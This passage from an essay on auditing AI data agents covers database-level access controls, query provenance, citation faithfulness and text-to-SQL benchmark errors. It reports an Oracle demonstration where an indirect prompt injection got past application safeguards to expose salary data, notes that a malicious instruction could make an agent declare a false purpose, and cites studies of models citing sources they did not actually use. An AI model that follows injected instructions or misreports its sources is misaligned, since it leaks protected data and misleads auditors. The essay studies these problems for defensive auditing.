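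Oracle has also demonstrated this with different interfaces. In one demonstration, a loan officer and an underwriter run the same SQL and the same embedding search, and the database restricts each person's results before any data reaches the model. Oracle says the rules also apply to its natural-language query tool, so two users can get different results even when the tool writes identical SQL for both. This supports the claim that permissions don't have to depend on the interface, at least for data inside one company's database.

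At an Oracle event in September 2026, the company showed an indirect prompt that got past an application's safeguards and exposed salary data. The same prompt failed when the database enforced the restrictions. *Oracle puts database security controls beneath AI agents* (Gayton, 2026) quotes Vipin Samar, who runs database security at Oracle, as saying, "We really cannot depend upon agents to enforce their own security."

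EDB (2026), which sells a version of PostgreSQL, has software that checks each query before it runs, using the user's permissions and a declared purpose, such as the agent's current task. The software then saves one record of the data accessed and another of why the access was allowed, including the policies applied. Those records would help an auditor decide whether the access was within the rules at the time, which an ordinary query log doesn't show.

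The declared purpose is only as reliable as whoever supplies it. If an agent can state its own purpose, a malicious instruction could make it state an acceptable one. The detail in the record also depends on how the agent reaches the data. According to EDB, its monitoring application can show decisions for agents that run inside its database extension, but for agents that connect through its MCP server, it reconstructs activity from the query logs, without agent identities or decisions.

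Oracle and EDB have a commercial interest in persuading customers to put these controls in the database. Their reasoning doesn't depend on that interest, and Summers and colleagues at Columbia also want to move rules for agents into the database. But the argument is mainly about constraining agents. A database can limit Marvin's agent to the right records without showing whether the agent's answer follows from them.

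### What the position concedes

Open search becomes harder as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues enlarged their collection to 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5% and the agent made about 122 tool calls per question, all of which an auditor might have to read. *GrepSeek* (2026) cut the average time for a shell search over 21 million documents from 5.39 seconds to 0.07 without changing the output, but a common word will still match far too many documents.

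The database makers' version also depends on formal queries at a lower level. Oracle's *Deep Data Security FAQ* (2026) describes a product for applications that "issue SQL against the same database objects", and EDB says its rules apply uniformly because all access eventually becomes SQL. Some software has to write the SQL, even if the agent doesn't. These controls wouldn't cover a folder of contracts on an ordinary file server unless the company moved them into the database.

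Ang and colleagues' point that a database can't follow data after it leaves applies here too. EDB accepts in a 2026 white paper that agents can summarise sensitive information or carry it into a model's working text in ways that traditional controls don't fully capture. It also accepts that a document uploaded for one purpose may later influence several agents' answers.

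## Does the record show which data produced the answer?

Access rules and logs show what an agent was able to read. To check an answer, an auditor also needs to know which rows or passages it came from. Database researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2000, and their methods identify the exact source rows for many SQL queries. But these methods cover only the result that the database returns, not the answer that a model produces after reading it.

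### Why North is in the result

A slightly simpler question about the shop makes the idea easier to follow. Which regions have had a refund?

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT o.region
FROM orders AS o
JOIN refunds AS r ON r.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The join matches each refund to its order, which gives four rows, three for North and one for South. DISTINCT then removes the duplicates, so the query returns North and South.

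In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a value such as "North". Its why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether it appeared in the result. Its where-provenance is the place in the source tables it came from.

Why-provenance consists of witnesses. A witness is a set of source rows that is enough on its own to put the value in the result. North has three witnesses: o1 with r1, o1 with r2, and o2 with r3. An older method called lineage lists every contributing row, here o1, o2, r1, r2 and r3. As Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) explain in *Provenance in Databases*, such a list doesn't show which rows are needed together, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that North needed all five.

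The where-provenance of "North" is the region cells of o1 and o2, since the database copied the word from both. This kind of provenance depends on how the agent words the query. If the agent wants the numbers of the refunded orders, it can select `o.order_id` or `r.order_id` from the same join and get identical results. The where-provenance is in the orders table for the first query and the refunds table for the second, so two agents with the same answer could leave different records.

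Why-provenance can also change with the wording of the query. But Buneman, Khanna and Tan showed that discarding every witness that contains a smaller witness leaves the same set for all equivalent queries.

A calculated value is not copied from any cell, so *Provenance Traces* (2008) gives sums no where-provenance. The shop's total of 100 would have none, even though it has source rows.

### Adding and multiplying rows

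Witnesses still leave out some of the detail of how a query combined the rows. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, recorded that detail with ordinary algebra. Each source row gets a label. When a join combines two rows, the database multiplies their labels, and when several combined rows lead to the same output, it adds them. For the region query, this gives:

```
North:  o1·r1 + o1·r2 + o2·r3
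South:  o3·r4
```

A product means the result needed both rows, and a sum means there were alternative ways to get it. There were three ways to get North and only one to get South.

Suppose the shop withdraws refund r1 because somebody entered it by mistake. An auditor can replace r1 with 0 in North's expression, which leaves o1·r2 + o2·r3. North stays in the result because the other part-refund on o1 and the refund on o2 each still justify it. If the shop withdrew r4 instead, South's expression would become 0 and South would drop out of the result. Replacing every label with 1 gives 3 for North, the number of times North would appear if the query kept duplicates.

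Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into the expression gives the same result as changing the source rows and rerunning the query, as long as the query only selects rows, picks columns, renames them, joins tables or merges results. If r1 turns out to be false months later, a company that kept the expressions could find every affected result without rerunning any queries.

The "semiring" in the title is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic. Order doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0, but there is no subtraction. Because of these rules, the provenance stays the same when an engine rearranges a query in standard ways to run it faster. For example, if the engine gathers the refunds on o1 before joining them to the order, the result is o1·(r1 + r2) + o2·r3, which multiplies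 out to the same expression as before, o1·r1 + o1·r2 + o2·r3.

The algebra matters more when a query uses the same table twice. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, an output row has the provenance 2s² + rs, which means the query can produce it in three ways. Two of them use input row s twice, and the third uses r and s once each. Another output row has the provenance 2r² + rs. Lineage would list r and s for both output rows, but if r is unreliable, only the first still has support, because the query can derive it from s alone.

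### What the bookkeeping costs

A database can record an answer's provenance while the query runs or reconstruct it later. Cheney and colleagues call these the eager and lazy approaches. The eager approach takes extra time and storage, but the provenance remains available even if the source data disappears. The lazy approach adds no work to the original query, but it needs the source data, the query and its output.

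Estimates of the overhead of the eager approach vary enormously, as Summers and Wu's figures showed. Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, reproduce a talk in which Tannen gave a figure of about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system. The overhead depends heavily on the query and on how much detail the database keeps, so a company would have to measure it on its own workload.

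*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a working PostgreSQL extension that tracks provenance for a large part of SQL, including sums and other aggregates. According to ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, recording where values came from adds overhead to every query, and users should turn it on only when they need it. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) reports that ProvSQL handles only some types of sub-query. The shop's original query for the total of 100 has a sub-query inside its EXISTS test, so ProvSQL may not be able to track provenance even for this simple query.

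The provenance of some answers is correct but not much help. Suppose a manager asks which orders were worth more than the average. The average is 50 and only o2 exceeds it, but all three orders affected the average, so o2's provenance is the entire orders table. *The Why and Where of Data Provenance* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2000) gives the same example with employees who earn more than the average salary. An auditor can read a whole table of three orders, but with three million, the provenance would hardly narrow the search.

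Questions about what is missing cause similar trouble, since the algebra has no subtraction. Suppose the shop takes a fourth order, o4, which nobody returns, and a manager asks for orders without a refund. Under the lineage rule that Cheney and colleagues give, the result o4 depends on its own row and on the whole refunds table. The rule is reasonable, because any row in that table could have ruled o4 out, but the auditor again gets a very long list.

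### Why the query log isn't enough

A standard query log doesn't record which rows produced an answer, even with pgAudit's table names added. An investigator could work out the rows later from the logged statement, but only if the data hasn't changed since the query ran.

Suppose that on the next day North takes an order for 25 and refunds it. The logged query for the value of North's refunded orders now returns 125 instead of 100. An investigator who combines yesterday's log with today's tables would get a correct account of 125, but the agent never saw that number. To explain the 100, the investigator needs either provenance that the database saved when the query ran or a snapshot, which is a preserved state of the data from that time.

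Saved results help less. If the agent asked for a list of orders, the saved list identifies them. If it asked for a total, the saved result shows that it received 100 but not which orders were included. Saving every result also creates a second copy of data that may be sensitive.

Scientific computing has records that come closer to what an auditor needs. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) describes a system that records the values each task used and generated, when it ran, and on which machine. The same approach would work for an agent's queries, but someone would have to build it, because a database's statement log doesn't do this by itself.

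### Rows returned and rows used

Even perfect provenance for the query wouldn't show which data produced the agent's answer. Suppose the agent retrieves all seven rows of both tables and replies that North's refunded orders were worth 100. The provenance of each returned row is the row itself. The answer should be based on o1, o2 and their refunds, but the database's records don't show whether the model used them. The model could also have reached 100 by counting South's order of 50 twice or by repeating a total from earlier in the conversation.

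An agent can also learn from a query that returns no rows. With the shop's original tables, a query for orders without a refund comes back empty, since all three orders have one. The agent might then tell the manager that every order has had a refund. That answer is correct and depends on every order and its linked refunds, but a row that isn't in the output has no lineage, so a record that lists only returned rows would contain nothing to support the answer. Some research systems, such as GProM, can compute "why-not" provenance, which explains why a particular row is missing. A simpler precaution is to save empty results along with the queries that produced them.

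The problem is larger for free-form retrieval, where dozens of passages may have reached the model. Researchers have tried to narrow these down by testing which parts of the text are enough to produce the answer, or by having the model cite its sources.

### Finding a passage that is enough

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) applies the idea of a witness to text. In one of its examples, journalists want to extract officers' names from police use-of-force records that cover more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. If a model gives a name from a 35-page file, a journalist may have to read the whole file to check the name.

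When a model answers a question using a full text, Lin and colleagues call part of that text a verifiable provenance if the same model, given only that part and the same question, produces an equivalent answer. The provenance is minimal if removing any single sentence from it changes the answer.

Lin and colleagues first tested two easier methods on five collections of questions about documents. For the first, they asked a model to list the sentences that had contributed to its answer, then checked whether those sentences alone reproduced it. The listed sentences did so in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, and current ones may do better. For the second method, they took the 10% of the text closest to the question by embedding similarity, which reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection.

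BLIP uses trial and error to find a part of the text that produces the original answer. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and the answer. Then it gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model returns the original answer. If that takes too many blocks, BLIP switches to binary search. It then deletes sentences from the remaining text, doubling the batch size as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores the sentences and goes back to deleting one at a time. It repeats this until it can't remove anything more.

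The recommended version of BLIP reduced the text to between 3% and 11% of its original length. This cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text would have cost more than 100 times as much on one collection.

BLIP keeps only text that reproduces the answer, so its output always does. A more informative test used tables where the researchers knew the correct source rows. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, while the three models named exactly the right rows for 58% to 83%. In a small study, eight participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in checking an answer, compared with 3.1 for passages from embedding search.

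None of this proves that the model used the passage when it first answered. Lin and colleagues say that their method "reverse-engineers" the answer afterwards, and they give examples of how it can go wrong. If the question asks for the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, the number 3 alone could pass as a minimal provenance, because the average is also 3. The same problem occurs in the shop example, where the average order is worth 50 and o3 alone gives that figure. In another example, the correct publication year for a paper comes from a reference-list entry about a different paper.

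A model that already knows the answer from its training could reproduce it when given an unrelated passage, or perhaps no text at all. A wrong answer can also pass the test if the same sentence misleads the model both times. BLIP would then direct the reader to that sentence, which might help them notice the mistake.

A database witness is more dependable because it follows from the query's fixed meaning. If o1 and r1 are enough to put North in the result of the region query, adding more rows cannot remove it. A model's answer, however, can change when more text is added. Lin and colleagues took passages that were enough to produce an answer and added other parts of the same document at random. Depending on the model, 88% to 94% of the longer passages still gave the same answer.

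BLIP is for text that a model has to read. For questions with an exact condition, such as which rows have a value of 4, Lin and colleagues recommend having a model write SQL and using the database's own provenance.

### Whether citations reflect what the model used

Instead of running tests like these, most retrieval systems have the model attach citations to its answer as it writes. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. A model can also answer from memory and then cite whatever passage looks suitable, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

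An auditor who only compares each statement with its cited source could miss an unfaithful citation, because the source can support the statement even if the agent didn't rely on it. That may be harmless if the auditor only wants to know whether the statement is true. But an investigator who needs to know which document influenced a decision could follow the citation to the wrong one.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and ran the model again.

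In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the altered summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

The planted words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of the claims on the four sets of questions. Khan and Bhuyan compared each result with a control that left the words out. In a variant where the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence, it cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them, so the words don't explain the high rate. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their figure of 57% calls for some caution.

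Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful than the original model, and one, R-Search, did slightly worse on all four sets. This isn't surprising, since the rewards never depended on the citations. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, but not a smaller one. It also gave every agent the same five passages, so the agents didn't search for themselves.

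The test can show that a citation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a citation that stays in place might still have nothing to do with how the model found the answer. To check, researchers have to look inside the model, as van Dort and Heuss (2026) did in *How Do LLMs Cite?* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Van Dort and Heuss ran the model on short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation. An early part of the network seemed to mark a name, such as Uganda, that occurred in both the document and the question, and this mark strongly affected whether the model cited the document. The model's internal state at the point where it produced the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that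 the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow matching of names.

This is fairly direct evidence that a citation doesn't have to result from using the source. But it comes from one small model answering very simple questions, and a larger model might work differently.

### Citations that pass through several agents

Research agents add another difficulty, since several models may handle the information before it reaches the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. It compared each agent's output with its input and sorted the errors into four types: making an unsupported claim, relying on input that had no citation, leaving out the citation, and giving citations that didn't cover everything the agent used.

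Agents that summarised or excerpted a single document made relatively few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the excerpts had a problem. The agent that turned search results into research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, and the orchestrator, which writes the final report, made them in 30.9%. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes.

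These figures are approximate because they come from an automated judge that matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 test sentences. They measure whether the input supports a claim and whether the citations came along with it, not whether the model relied on the source. The results are poor even by this easier standard. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) similarly reports that about 42% of a small research agent's cited claims had no support in the cited source, even in the agent's best configuration.

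Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Together, these changes made it about five percentage points more likely that a claim's citations supported it. Natural-language tool calls raise the same concern, since an agent that receives only prose from the system it calls has no rows or passages to cite.

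### What the query leaves to the model

Formal queries narrow the gap by moving work out of the model. How much they narrow it depends on what the agent asks the database to do. The shop's agent could reach its answer of 100 in several ways:

| What the agent requests | What the database returns | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The total for North's refunded orders | 100 | Copy the number |
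| A list of North's refunded orders | o1 and o2, with amounts | Add 40 and 60 |
| Both tables in full | All seven rows | Match, filter and add |

All of these requests are formal queries, and a database could log them equally well. But database provenance can explain the whole calculation only if the agent requests the total. If the agent requests both tables, the database acts as little more than a file store, and the auditor faces the same problem as with free retrieval. Requiring agents to use SQL therefore does little for provenance unless the database also does the calculating.

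*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, since a log of actions isn't enough. This is quite easy for a figure that comes straight from a query, because the agent's software can attach the query and its saved result to the figure, and an ordinary program can check that the 100 in the reply matches the 100 that the database returned. If the database also kept the provenance, an auditor could trace the reply to the individual orders without relying on the model's account of what it did.

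That check shows that the numbers match, but it doesn't quite prove that the model relied on the result. A company could test this by changing the returned figure to, say, 130 and running the agent again. If the reply still contained 100, the number must have come from somewhere else. The match is probably enough for most audits, because an auditor usually cares more about whether the data supports the figure than about what happened inside the model.

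The link between data and answer is much weaker for anything the agent adds in words. If it replies that North's refunds are "worryingly high", no query result contains that judgement. The agent may have based it on an email it read earlier, or on no particular source. Database provenance starts with the query, so it also doesn't show what led the agent to choose that query, which could depend on table descriptions, previous results and the manager's wording.

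Provenance can also be complete when the query is wrong. In the plain join that gives the wrong total of 140, for example, the provenance shows that the pairs o1·r1 and o1·r2 contribute 40 each and o2·r3 contributes 60. An auditor can see from this that o1 is counted twice, but has to know what the manager was asking to recognise that as a mistake.

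## Does the query ask what the user meant?

The total of 140 comes from a query that looks quite reasonable:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN refunds AS r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.region = 'North';
```

The join lists o1 twice, once for each of its part-refunds:

| order_id | refund_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | r1 | 40 |
| o1 | r2 | 40 |
| o2 | r3 | 60 |

The database adds up the amounts and returns 140 instead of 100, so the manager gets a figure that is 40% too high. It raises no error, because the query is valid and doesn't include a condition that each order be counted once. An auditor who checked the logging, permissions and repeatability could find nothing wrong, because the log entry would look normal, the agent has permission to read both tables, and rerunning the query on the same data would return 140 again.

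The plain join is safe only if an order can have at most one refund, which the query's text doesn't show. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system that looks for one-to-many relationships in the data and gives the model this information, partly to help it remove duplicates when necessary.

Recent models can still make this kind of mistake. In one test, *TrustDABench* (2026) added a second row for one product to a spreadsheet of range-hood launches, with the same barcode range but a quantity of 25 instead of 43. The correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported 1,176. This is a single case designed to cause trouble, but ordinary business data also contains conflicting duplicates.

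### Judging a query by its results

Researchers usually score text-to-SQL systems by execution accuracy. For each benchmark question, an annotator writes a gold query, which serves as the reference answer. A generated query counts as correct if it returns the same rows as the gold query on the same test database. Comparing results instead of wording makes sense because there are often several correct ways to write a query.

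However, a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. Suppose the agent uses `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which adds each different amount once, to try to avoid the double count. With the shop's data this gives 40 + 60 = 100, so the query would pass. But if o2 had also been worth 40, the right answer would be 80 and the query would return 40. Even the plain join would pass if the test database had no order with two refunds.

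*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters with a tool that looks for a small database on which the two queries give different results. The tool translates both queries into a logical formula that is true only if the results differ, and a solver then tries to find table contents that make it true. For example, if one query selects ids above 1 and the other selects ids above 2, the solver can produce a table whose only row has the id 2. The tool searches only small tables, because no method can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent.

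On BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, this stricter test lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems by 11.3% to 14.2%. Some of the drop came from errors in the benchmark, because when a system's query and the gold query disagreed, the gold query was often the wrong one. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator needed to exclude two codes, `-` and `+-`, but wrote `!= '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second part as a separate condition that is always false, so the gold query excludes only the first code. A correct query happened to return the same date of birth on BIRD's own database, so the official test missed the difference.

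In another example, one query counted patients and the other counted their examinations. Both returned 2. Klopfenstein and colleagues concluded that either query could be right because the question was ambiguous.

Execution accuracy can also reject good answers. In an example from Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026), an agent correctly calculated that 53.30% of returns had a warranty claim, but the test initially marked the answer wrong because the agent had named the column differently and also included the two counts behind the percentage. An auditor would probably want to see those counts. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) examined 930 translations that had failed on BIRD and found 627 cases of unneeded columns alongside the expected data.

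These are mainly problems for benchmarks, because a company usually has nothing to compare its agent's query with. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that no gold query exists for a question a user has just asked. Somebody has to read the query and judge whether it matches the question.

### How often annotators get it wrong

Benchmarks give some idea of how accurately trained people make that judgement. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2026) audited two of them. In both, each example consists of a question, sometimes with a note of background knowledge, and a gold query. BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, has 498 distinct examples. Spider 2.0-Snow has longer queries, and 121 of its gold queries were public.

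In the audit, an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model first checked each example by running test queries on the database, then wrote a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same mistakes in other examples from the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors that experts at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

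They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD Mini-Dev examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples. There were four types, and one example could have several:

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | The question asks for values strictly between two limits, but the query includes the limits | 77 | 37 |
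| The query misreads the data or the schema | An event has several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator has the subject wrong | The note equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean either of two columns | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

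The shop's mistake belongs to the most common type, misreading the data or the schema. In four of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples, a join or a similar operation multiplied the rows and the annotator didn't remove the duplicates.

The audit counts an ambiguous question as an error even if the gold query is a sensible reading of it, so 52.8% is not the share of wrong gold queries. The audit may also have missed some errors, because nobody systematically reviewed the examples that the AI agent had passed. In a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's larger development set, Jin and colleagues corrected 48 examples and changed the SQL in 41.

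They then used the 100 questions to score 16 open-source text-to-SQL agents before and after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to joint first, while Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. CHESS gained 12 of those points on questions where only the gold query had changed. In five of them, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, so CHESS had been marked wrong for removing them. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two points because it had been marked correct for making the same mistake as the annotators.

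The corrections changed much of the agents' ranking. Jin and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32. With 16 agents, unrelated rankings could easily reach 0.32 by chance. The exact positions aren't very reliable either, because a single question changes an agent's score by one percentage point.

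Other reviews also found many errors. Wang and colleagues corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), two hospital database engineers with more than five years of SQL experience reviewed 153 benchmark examples and judged 51 of the gold queries defective. The sample was stratified, so the share of defective queries in it, one third, is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The engineers also knew the study's hypothesis.

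These errors got through fairly careful procedures. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. Spider 2.0 corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and another 5% in a second. The annotators had the question, the schema and the data, which is more than many auditors will have. So if an auditor reads an agent's query and finds it plausible, that is only weak evidence that the query is right.

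### What current agents get wrong

Agents now rarely fail because they can't write working SQL. In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026), the database company ClickHouse tested 28 models on 201 questions that its employees had asked its internal analytics agent. The models queried an artificial copy of the company's data warehouse, with 18 tables and 865 columns. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% of the questions correctly. Only four models had any failures from runtime errors, and for three of those the share of failures was 2% or less. For every model with a substantial number of failures, wrong plans caused 53% to 82% of them.

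Claude Fable 5.1 had relatively few wrong plans, but 28% of its failures came from using the wrong data. Brown says it plans well and then picks "the wrong field or grain". The grain of a table is what one row stands for. The plain join in the shop example gets the grain wrong because its rows stand for refunds and the agent treats them as orders.

ClickHouse sells the kind of database that such agents use, but the test's larger weakness is how it set the correct answers. Three models from different companies answered every question separately, and an answer counted as correct if at least two models gave it. All three agreed on only 51.7% of the final questions, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked in the bottom third of the models tested. Brown accepts that two models can make the same mistake and says ClickHouse doesn't know how often this happened. The company also dropped 39 questions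 on which all three disagreed. Those were probably among the hardest or most ambiguous, so the agents might do worse on the full range of questions employees ask.

The Data Agent Benchmark, mainly from researchers at Berkeley, has 104 questions with answers that people checked. To build it, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies about what makes their data difficult and recreated those difficulties in public datasets. Each question spans at least two databases. The same book might be bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another, or its publication date might appear only in a sentence of prose. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57% correct on a single attempt. No agent got more than 70% of the questions right, even when one correct answer in five attempts was enough.

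Ma and colleagues attribute 90% of wrong answers to a wrong plan or a faulty implementation, and 11% to choosing the wrong data (the published percentages are rounded). A plan is wrong if it would give the wrong answer even when implemented correctly. For example, an agent asked for the average rating in a decade might average each book's ratings and then average those averages, which gives a book with two reviews the same weight as one with two thousand. An implementation error can be as small as a text search for "MALE" that also matches "FEMALE".

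The split between planning and implementation failures is uncertain. GPT-5 classified 57% of the failures as implementation and 31% as planning, but GPT-5.4 classified 44% as implementation and 42% as planning. When one of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's labels, 20 matched exactly. Still, both models found these two categories much more common than the others. The marking was also rather lenient, since it accepted any response that contained the correct answer, even alongside incorrect information.

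Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot from the agent's behaviour. In one dataset, the researchers had corrupted the identifiers differently from row to row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 53 tool calls per question when it was warned about this, and about 39 when it wasn't. Agents without the warning never discovered the problem and returned wrong answers, so a short, tidy transcript could mean the agent had missed something.

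Microsoft's engineers had a similar experience with their own agents, which reached about 75% accuracy on poorly documented databases. In most of the remaining failures, the query ran successfully but the agent had misunderstood the business. One query added up only five of the eight cost fields it needed, so its total was 46% too low. The engineers found that better descriptions of the data helped a great deal in general but didn't resolve this type of error. They recommend writing important formulas down instead of expecting a model to infer them.

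### Whether people catch the mistake

If a query doesn't ask what the user meant but still runs and returns a plausible number, a person has to notice the problem. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Half wrote the SQL by hand, and the other half used a commercial GPT-4o-based tool that showed them an editable query before they ran it.

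The people using the tool took 31% less time per question, but they answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It also shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14 if one person, for whom the tool kept timing out, is excluded. The study does show that a visible query does not guarantee a correct answer, even when the user can read SQL and every question comes with a hint about which columns to use.

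Most of the wrong answers in both groups came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also matched authors such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. Nothing on the screen suggested a problem, although anyone who knew that `%Adam%` also matches longer names could see the mistake in the query.

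Users' confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable think-aloud recordings from 11 participants. Those using the tool got 10 of the 23 tasks on which they said something positive wrong. Those who wrote their own SQL got 26 of 75 such tasks wrong, about the same rate as on tasks where they made no positive remark. Confusion was a better guide, since both groups were right less often on tasks where they expressed it. An auditor may therefore not learn much from an analyst saying that a result looked right.

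The study used an older model, and its participants received a fixed fee whatever their accuracy. They also had to produce answers, whereas an auditor's only job might be to find mistakes. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) comes closer to that situation. Researchers gave 26 people, from beginners to experienced SQL users, a series of generated queries that were all wrong and asked them to fix them. The participants had four kinds of support:

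| Support | Share fixed correctly |
|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation, with results for each step | 56% |
| Diagram of the query | 60% |
| Dialogue in which the system asks questions | 53% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. Participants fixed 73% of the easy queries but only 30% of the hard ones. They were better at fixing a wrong value or sort order than mistakes involving several tables, such as joins. The shop's error is a join mistake, although a simple one. Participants also had an advantage over auditors, because they knew that their task was to fix errors. An auditor with thousands of logged queries, most of them probably fine, has to find the wrong ones first.

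Most participants thought the step-by-step explanations helped them identify errors, but half found them useless for repairs. The questions in the dialogue were the least popular, with 16 of the 26 participants ranking them last. The system often misinterpreted the replies, and when one participant asked it to change a column in the output, it also changed a column in the join. Asking the user a question could still help when the original request is ambiguous, for instance when it doesn't specify whether a partly refunded order counts as refunded. This experiment didn't test that, because it started from queries that were already wrong.

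Later tools may do better. *SQLucid* (Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains each step of a query in plain language and lets the user edit the explanation. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's review, 30 participants completed 85% of their tasks correctly with it, compared with 67% for an earlier step-by-step tool and 56% for a dialogue system. It also narrowed the gap between beginners and experts. However, the team that built SQLucid ran this test, and the earlier tools had also done well in their own designers' tests before the larger comparison found no significant benefit.

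That step-by-step tool, *DIY*, also shows users a small relevant sample of the data so they can check the answer with a rough calculation. For the shop, a preview of the joined rows would show o1 twice, which would make the double count obvious. But the sample has to include an order with two refunds. If it contained only o2 and its one refund, the faulty query would give the correct answer on the preview, and the user might trust the query more than before. In an exploratory study with 12 people, some had trouble following the explanations of joins, so a preview might need a plain note that an order appears more than once.

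### Checking prose or a search trail instead

People who can't read SQL need something else to check. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of analyses that an AI had done, with the code hidden. The researchers made sure the accounts were faithful to the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found the most mistakes.

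The participants still missed many serious flaws. In one task, the AI had to estimate the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed. In another, the AI never considered raising advertising beyond its past maximum, and nobody noticed. People found explicit mistakes more easily than omissions. When a new group saw the account as a list of steps, eight of nine caught the single-price mistake, but only four of nine did when each step also included two alternatives. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks.

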